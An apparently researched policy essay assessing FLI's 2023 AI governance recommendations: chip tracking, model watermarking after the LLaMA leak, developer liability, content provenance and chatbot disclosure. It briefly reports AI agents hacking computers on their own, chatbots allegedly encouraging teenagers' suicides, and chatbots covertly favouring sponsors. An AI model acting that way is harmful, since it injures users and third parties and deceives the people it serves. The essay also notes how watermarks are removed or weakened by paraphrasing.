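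On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach both bills in the table to the defence bill, along with one on chipmaking equipment. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 it dropped a similar chip measure after Nvidia lobbied against it. An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

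The industry has questioned whether chip tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's own representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in China, but not which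 building it is in.

The Commerce Department could also choose a weaker form of checking, because the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March lists "periodic" inspections as one option. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. Shavit's firmware would save weights at random moments for a similar reason.

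Even a perfect location tracker would not do what FLI asked for, because it shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. It could help governments keep the register of chips that Shavit's system needs, but they would still need another way to find out whether someone was training a dangerous model.

### The LLaMA leak and model watermarks

Meta began sharing LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone put the weights online for anyone to download. FLI described the leak as the first time a major technology company's restricted language model had become public. Meta had not identified the leaker by the time FLI published its brief in April.

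The recommendation's title promises measures to "prevent and track" leaks, but the only measure in it is a mandatory watermark. FLI cited a review of the methods by Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, which describes two ways of marking a model:

- The developer can write a code into the model's weights. To find the code later, it usually needs access to the weights of the suspect model.
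- The developer can train the model to respond oddly to a secret set of inputs, called trigger data. It can then put those inputs to a suspect model. If nearly all the odd responses come back, the model is probably a copy. This works even when the thief offers the model only through a website.

A mark identifies a leaker only if each recipient gets a differently marked copy. Meta might have found out whose copy of LLaMA had leaked if it had marked each researcher's copy differently. The same mark in every copy would have proved only that the leaked model was LLaMA, which was already clear. FLI did not ask for separate marks, although its plan to take action against "identifiable leakers" depends on them.

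It is also uncertain how well the marks last. By 2020 researchers had already proposed ways to detect, suppress, remove and forge them. A thief can also copy a model without taking its weights, by asking it many questions and training a new model on the answers, and Boenisch warns that the mark may not fully carry over. A very sensitive test would recognise more altered copies but would also wrongly flag more honest developers' models. Boenisch's review covered only models that sort inputs into categories. Its findings may not apply directly to language models, so it is a weak basis for a legal requirement on all AI models.

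FLI wrote that watermarking gives "effective protection against stealing". Boenisch makes a similar claim in the abstract of a review, but later writes that inserting a watermark "does not prevent theft". Even if Meta had found the leaker and won in court, other people would have kept their copies. Governments could not confirm that everyone had deleted them, because the weights of today's best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

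A watermark could still deter some leaks, because a researcher whose copy is traceable has a good reason to keep it secure. The threat of a lawsuit would do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service, or a hacker who steals the developer's own copy.

Better security deals with those thieves more directly, and lawmakers have done more to require it. The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect both the models and the hardware they run on. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure the weights of unreleased models. These duties seem more useful than a watermark because they apply before anyone loses control of a copy.

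### When developers publish the weights themselves

Preventing the theft of a model keeps its capabilities from spreading only until another developer releases a comparable model for anyone to download. Meta released LLaMA's successor for public download in July 2023, four months after LLaMA leaked.

A watermark meant to identify a leaker doesn't help when a developer publishes its weights deliberately. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A government that wanted to stop such a model from spreading this way would therefore have to act before publication, for example through the limits on releasing weights that Tegmark proposed to the Senate, or before training, by controlling compute.

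An American or European law could restrict domestic developers, but it could not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China and publishing it. The United States can influence that company's access to compute mainly through export controls. International inspections of the kind Shavit designed would give more control, but only if China accepted them.

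## Who should pay for harm, and what should users be told?

"Policymaking in the Pause" recommends, as its fourth measure, that developers of general-purpose AI systems should pay for the harm their systems cause, even if they were careful. None of the main laws goes that far. The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, come closest, but an injured person must still show that the product was defective.

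The seventh recommendation concerns what people should know about AI-generated content and chatbots, and legislators have done more about it. The EU, China and California have all passed labelling laws that are in some ways stricter than FLI asked for. None of the three has adopted the recommendation's most ambitious idea, a general duty to build AI systems that put their users' interests first.

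### Strict liability and negligence

Negligence is the usual rule for accidents. The injured person must prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant's care is irrelevant and the injured person only has to prove the harm and its cause.

The difference matters for AI because nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $1 million and reduce the chance of a $100 million accident by two percentage points. The testing would prevent $2 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. A developer liable only for negligence might skip it in the hope that no court would consider it necessary. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for an accident whether or not it had done the testing, so testing would save it $1 million on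 average.

FLI's explanation doesn't fit strict liability well. It wrote that liability should "impose a financial cost for failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence. Under strict liability, developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were diligent.

FLI wanted the rule to cover general-purpose systems and any system likely to serve "critical functions", which a footnote defines as functions that could materially affect people's wellbeing or rights. That would include both hiring software and power station controls. Developers would also be liable for harm to "communities, and society", but FLI did not say who could sue on society's behalf or how a court would value the damage.

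### When the deployer cannot pay

Often one company builds a model and another deploys it. FLI asked whether a harmful decision is the fault of the developer, the deployer, the owner, the user "or the AI system itself". A Canadian tribunal rejected the last possibility in 2024, when it made Air Canada pay a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

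FLI recommended *joint and several liability* for developers and deployers. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of harm and a court finds the developer 30% at fault and the deployer 70%, but the deployer can pay only $2 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the remaining $8 million from the developer.

- Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The developer pays $3 million, the deployer pays what it can, and the victim recovers $5 million.
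- Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the full amount from either company. The developer pays $8 million and the victim recovers everything.

The developer could try to recover the extra $5 million from the deployer, but here the deployer has nothing left. Someone has to bear that loss, and the developer at least had a chance to choose its customers or require them to carry insurance. The rule is harsher on a developer that is only 1% at fault and still pays for nearly everything.

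FLI limited joint liability to deployments that the developer "explicitly or implicitly authorized". It is unclear whether publishing a model's weights for anyone to use counts as implicit authorisation.

### Would strict liability make AI safer?

The main argument for strict liability is that companies take more care when they bear the risks they create. Insurers could help, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents will charge reckless developers more. But insurers set prices using records of past losses, and they have few for new kinds of AI accident. They can also refuse to cover AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims involving generative AI.

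Under strict liability, a claimant must still prove causation. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison that library books also describe, it is hard to prove that the victim would have survived if the chatbot had not explained it. A criminal who misuses a model also seems more to blame than its developer, but FLI's strict liability rule has no exception for misuse.

Very large harms are a more serious problem for liability. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so its shareholders have no financial reason to care about the last $900 billion. And if an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive to prevent the disasters that worried FLI most, which is a good argument for combining it with audits.

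Strict liability could also discourage developers from publishing model weights, since they cannot withdraw a published model or monitor its use. That deterrent may be desirable for dangerous models, but FLI's definition of a general-purpose system also covers small models that universities publish for research.

"Policymaking in the Pause" does not discuss defences, caps on damages or insurance. American nuclear law addresses all three. It requires operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, and it caps what they owe.

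The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, fills in some details of the April 2023 recommendation. It would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, but only for the most capable models and only if the model is defective. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider the developer's testing, its safeguards and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model. Courts consider much the same questions in negligence cases, so the bill is milder than the 2023 recommendation.

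The bill is tougher in other respects. It voids contracts that make customers cover the developer's liability, and it requires developers to keep safety records for six years. If records are missing, a court may assume they would have counted against the developer. The bill also excuses a developer when someone else substantially altered the model, unless the developer should have known that releasing it would make the change possible. A developer that publishes weights would probably remain liable when someone removes the safeguards, because people do this routinely. The bill still has no cap and no insurance requirement.

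### Europe's two directives

When FLI wrote the brief, the EU was considering two liability laws. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made negligence easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault caused the harm.

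The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, shortly after US vice-president JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have contributed but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. One committee of the European Parliament had called it premature and unnecessary. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

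The other law, a revised Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. According to Inside Privacy, it now covers AI and other software, and people can claim for psychological harm. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new rights to evidence and new presumptions of defect and causation, so the directive does some of what the abandoned one would have done. Reed Smith notes that companies cannot contract out of it.

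The directive leaves out much of the harm FLI had in mind, including discrimination and purely financial loss, so someone refused a loan because of a biased credit score could not use it. It also keeps a defence for manufacturers who show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence. This could matter a great deal for AI, because FLI began its case for liability with the fact that developers often do not understand how their systems will behave.

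National governments have until 9 December to write the directive into their own law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date (Goodwin, *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime*, 2025), so claims over older products will fall under the old rules. In June, Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that many member states were making no progress. Claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for the new rights.

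### American bills and chatbot cases

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the surest route to safe AI was for its creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is close to FLI's position, but Bessent was defending existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports legal experts' doubts that existing law is enough. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

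Members of Congress have proposed several remedies, and the bills differ most in whether a careful developer would have to pay.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn and strict liability among the possible claims. A deployer would be liable for modifying or misusing the system, but could ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent. Like joint liability, this protects victims when a company is bankrupt, but it sends them to the developer first.

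Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since proposed a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill includes both criminal and civil liability and covers developers and operators. Stanciuc says developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is a negligence standard.

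The CLAIM Act, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October 2026, is the closest match to FLI's recommendation. It would make developers responsible for harm from their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue. That would help people who never agreed to use the product, such as the owner of a computer that an agent attacks.

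None of these proposals has become law. House committees approved eleven other AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists company liability among their priorities, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

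Since January 2026, a defendant in California cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

American courts have begun to apply ordinary product liability law to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge let a product liability claim proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The distinction matters because the US Constitution protects speech much more strongly than it protects a faulty design. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict or appeal ruling to guide other courts.

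In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product. Even under strict liability, the family and the company could have disputed causation and misuse.

### How to tell where content came from

The seventh recommendation asks for research and standards that would let a reasonable person tell whether online content is synthetic and whether someone has altered it. FLI wanted to require a watermark inside the model, for tracing leaks, but did not ask for compulsory watermarks on AI output.

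One approach is signed metadata. A camera or an AI tool adds a record of how the file was made, computes a short code from the content, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the content without adding a new signed entry, the code no longer matches it. C2PA, an industry standard that Adobe, Microsoft and others developed, works this way.

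Screenshots do not copy the metadata, and many websites delete it from uploaded files, so an unsigned picture could be real or fake. A valid signature can also mislead. In 2025 Nikon had to revoke its cameras' certificates after a user got a camera to sign an AI-generated image.

A statistical watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives copying. In a method for text that researchers at the University of Maryland published in January 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model picks each word. The model then slightly prefers green ones. If the two lists are equally long, about half the words in ordinary text will be green. In a text of *n* words with *G* green ones, the detector calculates how far the count is above chance:

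z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 150 of 200 words are green, z is about 7, which would almost never happen by chance. If 15 of 20 are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 2.2, and about one ordinary text in 50 would score as high, so the method is unreliable for short messages. Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark. If a paraphrase leaves 110 green words out of 200, z falls to 1.4, and about 9% of ordinary texts would score as high. Anyone who runs an open model can also switch the watermark off.

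Neither technique shows whether content is true, since an AI-written article can be accurate and a genuine photograph can have a false caption. FLI nevertheless introduced its recommendation by citing the need to separate facts from AI "hallucinations".

### Three labelling laws

The EU, California and China have gone beyond research and standards and made labels compulsory.

| Law | What it requires | Start dates |
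|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video; deployers disclose deepfakes and some AI-written news | 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving existing systems until February 2027 to add the marks |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users put hidden marks in images, audio and video, offer a visible label, and supply a free detection tool | 2 August 2026; large platforms from January 2027; new cameras and recorders from 2028 |
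| China's labelling measures | Providers add visible labels and metadata, including to text; platforms check uploads and label suspected AI content | 1 September 2025 |

California's law leaves out text, where watermarks are least reliable. China's law is the broadest because it requires platforms to look for unlabeled AI content. This catches some content whose metadata is missing, but platforms will sometimes label human work as AI-generated. China also lets users obtain content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. FLI wanted provenance standards to protect creators' privacy and freedom of expression, and these records could threaten both.

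### Chatbots, advertising and loyalty

FLI also asked governments to expand "bot-or-not" laws, which require disclosure when a person is talking to a chatbot. Its American example was a California law that covers only bots used to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026, another California law has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial whenever a reasonable user might think otherwise, and New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies more widely, requiring disclosure for AI systems that deal directly with people unless it is obvious that they are AI. The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) announced the GUARD Act, a bill that would require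 chatbots to disclose that they are AI nationwide and ban AI companions for minors.

Disclosure is easy to provide and prevents some fraud, but it only protects people from being mistaken about what they are talking to. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. People can become strongly attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

Users may also not know whose interests a chatbot serves. FLI worried that a chatbot might favour a certain airline when booking a flight, or favour diagnoses that lead to more profitable drugs. At a minimum, FLI wanted the company behind the chatbot to disclose such conflicts alongside the affected answer.

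OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and said it would label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence the answers. If OpenAI keeps to this, the advertisements themselves will meet FLI's minimum. A commercial preference hidden inside an answer is a harder case. FLI thought laws on sponsored content might not apply because the origin of an AI system's output is opaque. But passing off a paid recommendation as neutral advice is probably already deceptive under American and European consumer law, so the main difficulty is proving that it happened. A company that trains a chatbot to favour its own products, with no outside sponsor, is more likely to escape those laws.

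FLI's preferred solution was a duty to design AI systems that prioritise the user's best interests. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a similar rule for finance, which would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their use of predictive software. The commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The last part of the recommendation concerns fiduciaries, such as lawyers and financial advisers, who must by law act loyally and carefully for their clients. A fiduciary who uses AI would have to show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the system will observe comparable duties. That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, whereas civil cases usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. It is hard to see how an adviser could meet the criminal standard for a system whose developer cannot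 fully explain its behaviour.

FLI added that any breach should "otherwise" count as the human fiduciary's own. This could mean that advisers may use an unproven system at their own risk, which would change little because professionals are already responsible for their work. In June 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. If FLI instead meant that nobody may use an unproven system, the rule would come close to banning AI from legal and financial advice. No major jurisdiction has adopted that standard.

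The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would make professionals bear more of the liability. Under the text on Congress.wiki, developers who meet certain conditions would be immune from claims over errors when a "learned professional" uses their AI to serve a client. FLI's fourth recommendation would let the client sue the developer as well.
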